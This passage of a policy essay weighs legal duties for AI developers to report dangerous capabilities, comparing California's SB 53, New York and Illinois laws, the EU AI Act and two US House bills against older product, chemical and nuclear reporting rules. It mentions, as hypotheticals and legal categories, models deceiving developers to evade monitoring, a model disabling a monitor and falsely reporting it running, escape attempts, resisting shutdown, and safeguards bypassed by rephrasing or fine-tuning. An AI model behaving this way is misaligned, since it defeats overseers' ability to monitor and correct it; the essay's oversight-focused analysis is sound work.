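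Information can also stall inside a company. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in at Hugging Face. A duty to report probably would not have covered such general concerns. But it would give an employee who found something specific a legal reason to insist that managers report it.

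A developer that delays a launch to deal with a dangerous capability bears the whole cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company who could have been harmed by the model's misuse. Economists call this an externality. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore disclose less, and fix less, than the public would want.

Under voluntary disclosure, a government also can't tell whether a developer that reports nothing has found nothing. If it receives three reports in a year, developers may have found three dangerous capabilities or thirty. Under a duty to report, a developer that files nothing is in effect declaring that it has found nothing, and it risks a penalty if that is false. Gailmard and colleagues cite evidence that voluntary systems miss many events even where the people reporting have legal protection. Mandatory systems miss some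 too, but an authority that later discovers an omission can punish it.

At present, a developer that announces a dangerous capability may face lawsuits or restrictions that a silent rival avoids. Requiring every developer to report would remove the competitive disadvantage of disclosing, at least among companies under the same law.

### Objections and replies

Supporters of reporting have raised two of the main objections to it. Gailmard and colleagues warn that a vague or broad duty can swamp an agency with trivial reports, which makes the serious ones harder to find. It can also produce too few reports, because a company can't report an event it doesn't recognise as reportable. Both problems are worse for dangerous capabilities, since almost any general-purpose model can do something that would help a criminal.

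One proposal is to start with a short list of severe events and lengthen it with experience, as the US drug regulator did with Sentinel, its system for monitoring the safety of medicines. California has similarly amended its breach law several times, for example to cover biometric identifiers. The small number of frontier developers would also limit the number of reports. Ten developers each filing one report a week would produce 520 a year, which a small office could read, though it could not investigate them all.

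The Trump administration objects mainly to the burden on industry. The president refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" in his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) supports voluntary engagement with the government but warns that even a voluntary review could favour established companies and slow innovation.

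Both objected mainly to licensing and to government review before release. A duty to report is much less of a burden, since the developer has usually run the tests already and doesn't have to wait for permission to launch. Someone still has to investigate ambiguous results, though, and a start-up has fewer lawyers than Google to help it comply. Legislators could exempt small developers, but their models can be just as dangerous.

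Companies have better reason to worry about legal exposure. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. A detailed report to the government could become the plaintiffs' best evidence. The law firm WilmerHale, in its briefing *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advises companies to think carefully before making even voluntary commitments, and to keep them consistent with what they tell Congress and regulators. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, wants clearer protections so that companies will share more.

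Gailmard and colleagues propose a safe harbour under which a developer that reported promptly and openly would escape punitive enforcement, unless it had committed misconduct or been wilfully negligent. This answers much of the objection, but a wider safe harbour that also kept reports out of private lawsuits could deprive injured people of evidence they need.

In the United States, opponents can also argue that a duty to report is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. The social media company X relied on the amendment to challenge a California law that required reports on content moderation, and in 2024 a federal appeals court held that those requirements were probably unconstitutional. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. In their view, classifying AI research would be a "classic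 prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before it takes place.

A duty to report does not ban anything, and American courts have long allowed governments to require businesses to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information. X won its case largely because the law would have made it reveal its opinions on contested subjects such as hate speech. A statement that a model completed a particular hacking task is much closer to plain fact than a statement that the model poses an unacceptable risk to society, which involves more opinion, so a requirement to make it would be easier to challenge. The duty is therefore more likely to survive in court if it asks mainly for test results and events rather than judgments.

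The most sweeping objection is that disclosure reassures people without protecting them. *California's Disclosure Gambit*, a Stanford Law School essay on the state's SB 53, warns of an "appearance of regulatory oversight". The law, signed in September 2025, makes developers publish information about their safety practices and report certain incidents, but it doesn't stop them from releasing a model that fails their own safety tests. The essay also says that the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation may be trivial for such companies, and that financial disclosure rules did not prevent the crash of 2008.

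This argument is strong against relying on disclosure alone but much weaker against requiring it. An authority can hardly set or enforce a safety standard if it doesn't know what the models can do. California's governor had already vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have barred the release of models that failed defined safety tests, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 was probably no law at all. False reassurance becomes a serious danger if legislators treat the problem as solved once disclosure is required.

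### Duties that apply before anyone is hurt

Older American laws on consumer products, chemicals and nuclear parts are a better model for reporting dangerous capabilities than breach laws are, because they make companies report a hazard even if it has not yet injured anyone.

| | Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b) | Toxic Substances Control Act, section 8(e) | Nuclear rule on defects, 10 CFR Part 21 |
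|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment | A defect, or a failure to comply with the rules, that could create a substantial safety hazard |
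| Clock | "Immediately", in practice 24 hours, after an investigation that should normally take no more than 10 working days | "Immediately", in practice 30 days for most findings | 60 days to evaluate, 5 working days to tell a senior officer, then 2 days for a first notice |
| Recipient | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Environmental Protection Agency | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Publication | Usually none until a recall or other formal action | Yes, apart from confidential business information | Yes |

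Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to report hazardous products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, even if no one has been injured. Companies have often waited for injuries anyway. Peloton began receiving reports in 2018 that its Tread+ treadmill was pulling people and objects underneath it. According to the Commission, there had been more than 150 such incidents by the time Peloton filed its report, including 13 injuries and the death of a child. In 2023 the company agreed to a $19 million penalty, which also covered its distribution of recalled machines. That year a jury convicted two executives of failing to report dehumidifiers that could catch fire, the first individuals convicted of this offence.

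Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, passed in 1976, comes closest to a duty to report capabilities because it covers toxicity, which is a property of the chemical itself and not a manufacturing fault. An animal study can be enough to require a report, and the Environmental Protection Agency tells companies not to wait for conclusive proof.

For years, however, companies and the agency disagreed about which results had to be reported. In 1991 the agency offered capped penalties to companies that searched their files for studies they should have submitted. More than a hundred companies took part and handed over roughly 11,000 studies and reports. The offer was effective, but so large a backlog suggests that the reporting duty had worked badly for more than a decade.

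Even then, some findings went unreported. According to the agency, DuPont had evidence in 1981 that PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus, but failed to report it. The agency learned of the evidence about twenty years later from a lawyer who was suing the company. In 2005 DuPont settled this and other allegations without admitting liability, agreeing to pay $10.25 million and to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects.

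The nuclear rule, in force since the 1970s, applies to reactor operators and to the companies that supply their parts. A supplier that can't judge whether a defect is dangerous must tell its customers, so that the customers can judge for themselves. AI developers face the same difficulty, because they may not know what their customers have connected a model to. The rule's time limits suit AI less well, because they allow nearly ten weeks between the discovery of a fault and the first notice, and many people could use a dangerous model in that time.

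In 2011 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general found that more than a quarter of reactor operators were not properly reporting defects. One cause was that some operators thought they had to report a defect only if it fell under a separate set of rules on events at power plants. An AI law that covered both incidents and capabilities could easily cause the same mistake, unless it made clear that developers must report a dangerous capability even if it has not led to an incident.

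The word "defect" suits some AI problems better than others. A model that deceives its users is defective, much like a treadmill that traps children, but a model that can find flaws in software may be working exactly as its developer intended. The test for reporting chemical risks, "substantial risk", covers both cases.

Even that test might not cover a capability that a developer merely can't rule out, because doubt isn't necessarily information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the capability exists. AI developers also have no way of testing for dangerous skills that is as settled as toxicologists' standard animal studies, so two companies could reach different conclusions about whether to report similar results.

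The record of these three laws suggests that such duties are feasible, since industries with valuable secrets have lived with them for about fifty years. But under each law companies withheld important information, and the authorities sometimes took many years to find out.

### Adverse-event reporting

Gailmard and colleagues instead favour adverse-event reporting, which medicine uses to collect reports of drugs' side effects after the drugs go on sale. They reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the design of 11 systems, including California's for data breaches. On that basis, they recommend a mixture of compulsory and voluntary reports.

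Developers would have to report a narrow class of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour that emerges in a model, and security breaches. Users and companies that build on the models could report less serious harms voluntarily. Where possible, existing agencies would handle the reports in their own fields. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, would receive reports about AI in medical devices through the system it already runs. This would save money and avoid duplicate reports, though someone would have to make sure a problem affecting several fields reached every agency concerned.

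Experience with medicines suggests that such reports are most useful when outsiders can study them. RADAR, a partnership between academic researchers and regulators that began in 1998, identified harmful reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials had missed. According to Gailmard and colleagues, it also found problems faster than the drug regulator did alone. All 11 systems they compared give the public at least limited access to their data.

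The number of reports can mislead without some measure of use. Ten complaints about a model are alarming if it has a thousand users but may be trivial if it has a hundred million. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say authorities need figures on how widely people use a model and what they ask it to do. Developers hold those figures too, so a reporting duty would have to cover them.

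Adverse-event reporting has a more basic limit when applied to dangerous capabilities, because a report is "triggered by a realized event". Gailmard and colleagues count this as an advantage, since companies have less discretion over whether an accident occurred than over how to describe their own risks. Their definition also includes near misses, so it would cover a model that broke out of a test environment and did no damage. But a worrying test result is neither an accident nor obviously a near miss, so a law would need a separate duty to report capabilities, closer to the one for chemicals.

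### What the voluntary arrangements cover

Under Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, the head of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order contains no duty to report, and it rules out using these provisions to create compulsory licensing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that it also omits a national "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models, which the administration had floated within the previous six months.

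The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. The text was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* who had access to it.

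Critics also dispute that the framework is voluntary. Two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported in July that the administration had later approved a general release. The Center for American Progress calls this a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion. If they are right, the government may already learn a good deal about new models, but under rules the public can't read and officials can change at will.

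Even a framework that every company followed would leave gaps. The order concerns hacking and doesn't mention biological weapons or models that deceive their users. It also provides for access before a model's release, but people often discover what a model can do months after it. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether it goes further than the order.

A second voluntary arrangement followed on 29 September, when President Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised stronger internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism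 for enforcing it.

The companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls in place by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Since the auditors report to a committee of each company's own board, a company could document a dangerous capability thoroughly and still tell nobody outside the company. However, according to the accord, it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

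The Frontier Model Forum's scheme comes closer to a system for reporting capabilities. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and "capabilities of concern". *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* defines these as capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or autonomous action. Members can share what they find before anyone has been harmed.

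A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and had used it to make their models safer. The Forum gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether members shared everything important or only what suited them. It plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers and, as needed, to build channels to governments. Its director, Meserole (2026), said at a June hearing that he had joined because the public and policymakers would need "trusted and credible channels" for information about frontier AI.

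The Forum already expects some developers to brief agencies informally about new capabilities, on terms both sides agree to. These briefings can begin before the evidence is strong enough for a formal report, so they are worth keeping even if reporting becomes compulsory. A badly drafted duty to report could discourage them. If a message to a rival or an agency could later be used to prove that a developer knew about a capability and reported it late, the developer's lawyers will advise it to send fewer messages.

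## Deciding what must be reported

No law in force in the United States requires a developer to report a dangerous capability as such. California's SB 53 covers four kinds of incident, three of which must be reported only if harm has occurred, and New York and Illinois have copied its definition almost word for word. One bill in Congress would require developers to report what a model can do, whether or not anyone has used it to cause harm. Such a law is harder to write because it has to define a capability and set the level at which it must be reported.

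### The laws and bills compared

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July. Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the rest later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) seems to date the duty to report incidents from January 2028.

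The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets out how developers can comply.

Two bills are before Congress. Representative Nathaniel Moran sponsors H.R. 9477, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), and Representative Jay Obernolte sponsors H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

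| | SB 53 (New York and Illinois nearly the same) | EU AI Act and code | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", normally above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Those training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Those the Commerce Department designates |
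| Stolen weights | Only if death or injury results | Yes, under the code | Yes | Yes, and serious attempts |
| Loss of control | Only if death or injury results | Only if serious harm results | Yes | Yes, including attempts to escape control |
| Model deceives its developer | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Only if serious harm results | Same as SB 53 | Yes |
| Dangerous capability | No | Not as an incident, but the code covers it in a risk report | No | Yes: hacking, weapons, automated AI research |
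| Near miss | No | Only through the code's risk report | No | Yes, if luck prevented the harm |
| Exemption for tests | For deception that the test was designed to elicit | None stated | Same as SB 53 | Narrower than SB 53's |

The AI Incident Reporting Act differs from the others in how it determines which developers are covered. The Commerce Department would set the thresholds by regulation, giving particular weight to whether a model has the capabilities that developers must report. A model would therefore come under the law partly because the department already had reason to think it dangerous. A new company with an unexpectedly capable model might not have to report until the department recognized what the model could do. But the bill can also cover a company that fine-tunes someone else's model until it crosses the threshold, which matters for models whose weights anyone can download.

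### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four things, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
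4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A developer does not have to report the theft of its model's weights if the thief does nothing visible with them. If someone later uses the copy to hurt people, the developer has to report only once it can connect the injury with the theft. Under California's original breach law, SB 1386, by contrast, the theft of the data was enough to require notice.

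The provision on catastrophic risk doesn't make clear whether developers must report harm below the law's threshold. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. If a model helped someone make a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds but killed three, the state could argue that the risk materialised when the attack took place. The developer could reply that the law defines the risk by its size, and that nothing of that size happened. Adding words such as "harm of any size" would settle the matter.

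Deception is the only one of the four kinds of incident reportable under SB 53 that requires no harm. It is also the only one that must happen outside an evaluation to be reportable. If a model escaped from a test and injured someone, the developer would still have to report it. The news site Mission Local mentions "dangerously deceptive model behavior" but mistakenly describes all the reportable incidents as happening outside an evaluation.

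The deception provision is nevertheless narrow. It applies only when a model deceives its developer, so it does not cover a model that deceives a customer or one that openly refuses to shut down. A developer that catches its model falsifying a log must also decide whether the episode makes a disaster with more than 50 victims materially more likely, and reasonable engineers could disagree about that.

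SB 53's findings suggest a wider purpose for incident reports, presenting them as a way for the government to respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". But a capability that emerges without deception or harm falls outside the law's definition of a reportable incident. The law provides for a yearly review of some definitions, starting by January 2027, but that review covers which models and developers the law applies to, not what they must report.

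Legislators can require reports of incidents in which nobody was hurt, as New York's legislature did in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version covered the theft or escape of weights, a model acting without a user's request, the failure of important controls and unauthorised use, provided the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, and the compromise used much of the California text. The amended act, in the New York State Senate's version, has California's injury conditions for stolen weights and loss of control.

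### Removing the injury condition

The FRONTIER Act keeps California's four kinds of incident but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count, and so would any loss of control. A developer that found signs in its logs that a model had been copied would have to report the theft while there was still some chance of tracing the copy.

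Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines "loss of control". This matters less in California, because the injury condition excludes almost all incidents anyway. Without that condition, the phrase might cover a coding assistant that deletes the wrong folder and carries on for a minute after its user tells it to stop. "Unauthorized access" could similarly include an employee opening a file with a colleague's password. A drafter could keep the wider duty but exclude such cases by defining loss of control as, for instance, a model acting beyond its developer's limits and either reaching external systems or resisting attempts to stop it.

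The EU's definition falls between the two. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, so the threshold is far lower than California's for catastrophic harm, but some harm is still required. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights.

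### Capabilities and near misses

The AI Incident Reporting Act is the only one of these laws and bills that treats a capability as reportable in itself. It lists three:

- **Hacking:** capabilities that "could materially enable or accelerate" attacks on important software, industrial systems or infrastructure, on a scale or with a speed or sophistication that could seriously threaten national security or public safety.
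- **Weapons:** capabilities that could do the same for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, by giving "uplift" to people who would not otherwise have such abilities.
- **AI research:** evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate the development of advanced AI, where the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for security or safety.

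The bill's provision on AI research uses the word "unprompted" without defining it. Models normally work on instructions, so if the word means that nobody asked for the work, the provision leaves out the most likely evidence, which is the developer's own experience of giving the model research tasks. If it means only that nobody gave step-by-step guidance, the provision covers much more.

Developers must also report near misses, but only when something other than their safeguards prevented the harm. If a user gets a workable attack plan from a model and then loses interest, the developer has to report it. If a filter blocks the plan at the last moment, the developer usually doesn't have to. This rule limits the number of reports, since filters block harmful requests all the time. But the government wouldn't learn about safeguards that almost failed, which might be a better warning than the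 failures it does hear about.

Developers would have to report a model's attempts to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain access it should not have, even if safeguards stop them. The Commerce Department could add capabilities and incidents to the list by regulation, without a new act of Congress.

The EU's code of practice takes a different approach, requiring a developer that signs it to give the EU's AI Office a report on a new model's risks and its reasons for regarding them as acceptable. The developer must revise the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that those reasons no longer hold, for example because the model has gained new tools or has been involved in a near miss. The regulator therefore learns of a dangerous capability when the developer corrects its safety case. This avoids having to list capabilities in advance, but it depends on how specific the original reasons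 were, because a developer that made only vague claims would have little to correct.

### How much help is material

The hacking and weapons provisions both depend on the phrase "materially enable", which the AI Incident Reporting Act does not define. A hypothetical trial shows the difficulty. A developer recruits 100 people without laboratory training and gives them a harmless task that stands in for one step in making a biological weapon. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model.

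| | Succeeded | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 50 | 8% |
| Internet and model | 13 | 50 | 26% |

The model more than tripled the success rate, but three-quarters of the people who used it still failed, and the task was only one step in making a weapon. The trial was also small. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 32 percentage points, so the true benefit might be slight or very large. Whether a developer called this result material would depend on how cautious it was, and neither answer would be obviously wrong.

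A numerical rule would make the answer more predictable, but the answer would depend on how the rule measured the increase. A law covering any model that doubled people's success rate at making a weapon would cover one that raised it from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, which is one extra success for every 1,000 people who tried, but not one that raised it from 40 to 60 percent, which is 200 extra successes. A rule based on percentage points could miss a small increase that matters because the weapon is so dangerous.

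The wording on hacking has a different problem. Models get better at finding software flaws as they get better at programming, so nearly every new frontier model may soon be able to "accelerate" attacks to some degree. Developers would then routinely file a report for each model. A few dozen such reports a year would do no harm, but the government could not use them to identify which model to worry about unless each report compared the new model with its predecessors.

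A drafter could instead use thresholds that developers already have. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A law could require a report when a model reaches one of those thresholds, or when the developer adds safeguards because it cannot rule out that the model has reached it. This rule would have covered the 2025 releases in which developers took precautions against biological misuse without proof that the danger existed. But developers write their own thresholds and would have a reason to make them high or vague. The state could limit this by setting a minimum threshold.

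### Information that is already public

Under SB 53, a risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broad, general-purpose AI model). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* and the New York act have the same exclusion. The exclusion makes sense for a chatbot that repeats a textbook, because people could still read the textbook if the chatbot were withdrawn.

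SB 53's exclusion for public information is harder to apply when a model does something useful with public facts. A hundred scientific papers may each contain one fragment of a method. A model that selects the right fragments, puts them in order and explains why a user's last attempt failed has given help that none of the papers could. The law probably still covers such help, because the exclusion requires the information to be public in a "substantially similar form", and a collection of papers is not similar in form to a tailored plan. But the exclusion refers to "information that a frontier model outputs", and a developer could argue that each piece of information was public even though the advice as a whole was new. A law could avoid this argument by requiring a comparison of what people can achieve with and without the model, as in the invented trial.

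The phrase "other than a foundation model" is worth keeping. Without it, each developer could excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's, and a dangerous capability would stop being reportable as soon as two companies had it. The FRONTIER Act copies the exclusion but undermines it by defining catastrophic risk to cover only weapons assistance "that is not publicly available". A developer could say that help from any rival's chatbot is publicly available. The AI Incident Reporting Act has no explicit exclusion and relies on uplift, which leaves the Commerce Department to choose what a model is compared with.

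### Behaviour seen in tests

Developers provoke bad behaviour to study it. If they had to report every deception that a test produced, they would file thousands of worthless reports or, worse, run fewer tests. SB 53 therefore exempts deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". But tests are also where a developer is most likely to discover that its model deceives people, and SB 53 lets the developer keep even the clearest result of such a test private.

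The exemption for tests designed to elicit deception may not cover deception that arises in other tests. For example, during a test of hacking skill, a model might switch off a monitoring program and then report that it is still running. The developer designed the test to elicit hacking, so the exemption arguably does not apply. The developer could reply that any test of dangerous abilities encourages such behavior. Legislators who want unplanned deception reported should say so in the law, because it is better evidence of a model's tendency to deceive than deception a test was designed to elicit.

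To separate the two, the AI Incident Reporting Act exempts behaviour seen in a test only if the test alone elicited it, the test was designed to do so, the model was "not in production deployment" and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in real use. The last condition is an improvement, since it makes developers report the results that matter outside the laboratory. However, the deployment condition is ambiguous. It may mean that the test must take place away from real users, or that the model must be unreleased. On the second reading, a developer would have to report every successful attempt to make a released model misbehave, and might decide not to test for misbehaviour.

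The bill rightly has no exemption for tests of hacking and weapons capabilities, because a model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do it, regardless of why the developer asked it to.

### Discoveries after release

The AI Incident Reporting Act probably covers capabilities that a developer discovers only after release, though its wording is clumsy. The duty to report begins when a developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity "has occurred". That wording fits an event such as a theft but not a capability, and a developer could claim that a skill present since training "occurred" before the law applied. However, the bill also requires a report to give the date on which the developer discovered the information and to describe the "incident, behavior, or capability", which suggests that later discoveries count. The bill would be clearer if the duty began when a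 developer "has discovered that a model has or may have" a reportable capability.

Any such law needs to specify whether a developer must report capabilities it already knows about when the law takes effect. Without a rule, the government might know least about the most dangerous models in use. The law also needs to specify whether a developer must report the same capability again for each new model. It would be reasonable to require a new report only when the capability has grown substantially or become available to many more people.

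Discoveries of this kind fall into a gap between SB 53's duties. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. That duty doesn't apply when a developer learns something new about a model that hasn't changed. The FRONTIER Act counts more things as modifications, including releasing the weights, adding a feature or letting customers fine-tune the model. But these are all actions by the developer, so a new tool built by an outsider would not count as a modification, even if it made the model dangerous.

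### Exemptions in breach laws

Breach laws have had to separate serious cases from trivial ones for more than twenty years, and they mostly require notice when there is doubt. The GDPR, for example, excuses a report only when a risk is unlikely. HIPAA, the American health privacy rules, presumes that improper access to medical records is a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that the records were compromised. The organisation must consider how sensitive the records were, who obtained them, whether that person actually looked at them and how far the risk has been reduced.

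Florida lets a company skip notifying individuals if it investigates, consults the police and reasonably concludes that the breach is unlikely to cause financial harm. The company must put its conclusion in writing and send it to the state. California has no exemption for low-risk breaches.

The AI laws reverse the presumption in favor of reporting. In California, a developer must report a model's deception only if the episode demonstrates a higher risk, so it can stay silent when the evidence is unclear. The AI Incident Reporting Act is more demanding because it covers capabilities that "could" pose serious risks. But a developer has to report a capability only if it knows or reasonably believes that the capability exists, and developers have often been unable to say whether one does.

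Copying the GDPR's presumption would go too far, since no developer can show that a general-purpose model is unlikely to help anyone commit a crime. Florida's written conclusion is a better precedent. A developer with evidence of a listed capability could decide that the capability was not serious enough to report, but would have to record its reasons and give them to the authority on request. Kesari's result on low-risk exemptions gives this approach weak support, since the chance of an exemption may have made companies investigate more carefully.

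A reporting law could exempt stolen weights that were encrypted, as data breach laws have done for personal data, because a thief without the key cannot run the model. The AI Incident Reporting Act partly allows for this, because an attempted theft counts only if it had a "credible prospect" of success. The FRONTIER Act does not, so a developer might have to report a theft of weights that the thief cannot use. An exemption would also encourage developers to encrypt their weights, as similar exemptions did for companies holding personal data. The exemption should end if the thief also takes the key, and it could not cover weights copied from a running system, where they are usually in readable form.

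The law should require developers to report dangerous capabilities based on what a model can do without its safeguards, and let them describe the safeguards in the report. Breach laws can exempt encrypted data, but a model's safeguards don't justify a similar exemption because they are much easier to defeat than good encryption. Users regularly get past them by rephrasing a request, and anyone who has the weights can remove them by fine-tuning.

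### Periodic reports

Regular reports avoid some of these difficulties because the developer does not have to decide whether a particular finding is serious enough to report. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose. Developers submit these summaries through the same online portal as incident reports, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Illinois will require similar summaries, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require them too, but a federal official would have to agree to any other schedule.

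Requiring summaries of the risks from internal use makes sense because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, and outsiders cannot notice problems during that time. A series of summaries can also show a risk growing before any single result looks alarming. But a finding made the day after one summary may go unreported for nearly three months, and a summary can leave out details an official would need to judge the finding. The duty does not cover risks from public use.

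An earlier federal scheme required test results instead of summaries. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to demand information from companies developing the largest models. They had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. These included results on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The order covered models even if they had safeguards meant to block their dangerous capabilities.

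In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning this into regular quarterly reporting. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so there is little evidence of how well the scheme would have worked. Its design is still useful to someone drafting a law, because a developer could not withhold a test result by arguing that it was not dangerous enough. A requirement to report factual results is also easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than a requirement to report opinions about risk. But the developer could avoid bad results by not running the tests.

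Periodic and urgent reports work best together. Officials who regularly received test results would know what is normal for a frontier model, and could tell whether an urgent report described something new.

### California's plans for 2027

California has begun to reconsider its definition of an incident. In *Executive Order N-9-26*, issued on 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials to study changes to the state's AI laws, including updating the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", among them those that large developers had recently reported. The order also mentioned AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months.

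The recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists expanded incident reporting among them but gives no new definition. It also proposes that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training and after release, and gain the power to limit AI that designs its own successors. State standards could set the common thresholds that a duty to report capabilities needs, and independent testing would produce results that the developer did not control.

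Scott Singer and colleagues had taken a similar view of incident reporting a week earlier in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026). They describe SB 53 as a first step and say the state must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

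### One finding under each law

The invented trial can show how much the choice of trigger matters. Suppose the developer released the model in July 2026 and runs the trial in March 2027, after outsiders connect the model to new laboratory software. Thirteen of the 50 people who use the model succeed, compared with four of the 50 who work without it. As far as anyone knows, nobody has misused the model, and it hasn't deceived anyone.

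Under SB 53, the developer does not have to report the result. Nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer. Because the trial concerns public use, the developer can leave it out of the next quarterly summary, and it does not owe a new transparency report for an unchanged model. It may stay silent about the risk, as long as it makes no materially false statements. The New York and Illinois laws do not require the developer to report the result either.

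The **FRONTIER Act** would not require an incident report either, even though it drops the injury condition for theft and loss of control. The largest developers might still have to reveal the result indirectly. The bill would make them hire an independent organisation to assess their safety work and report to the Commerce Department at least every six months. The organisation would have access to the developer's records, so it would probably find the trial.

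In the **EU**, the result is not a serious incident, because no harm has followed. A developer that had signed the code of practice would probably have to revise its risk report, especially if it had told the AI Office that the model gave novices no significant help.

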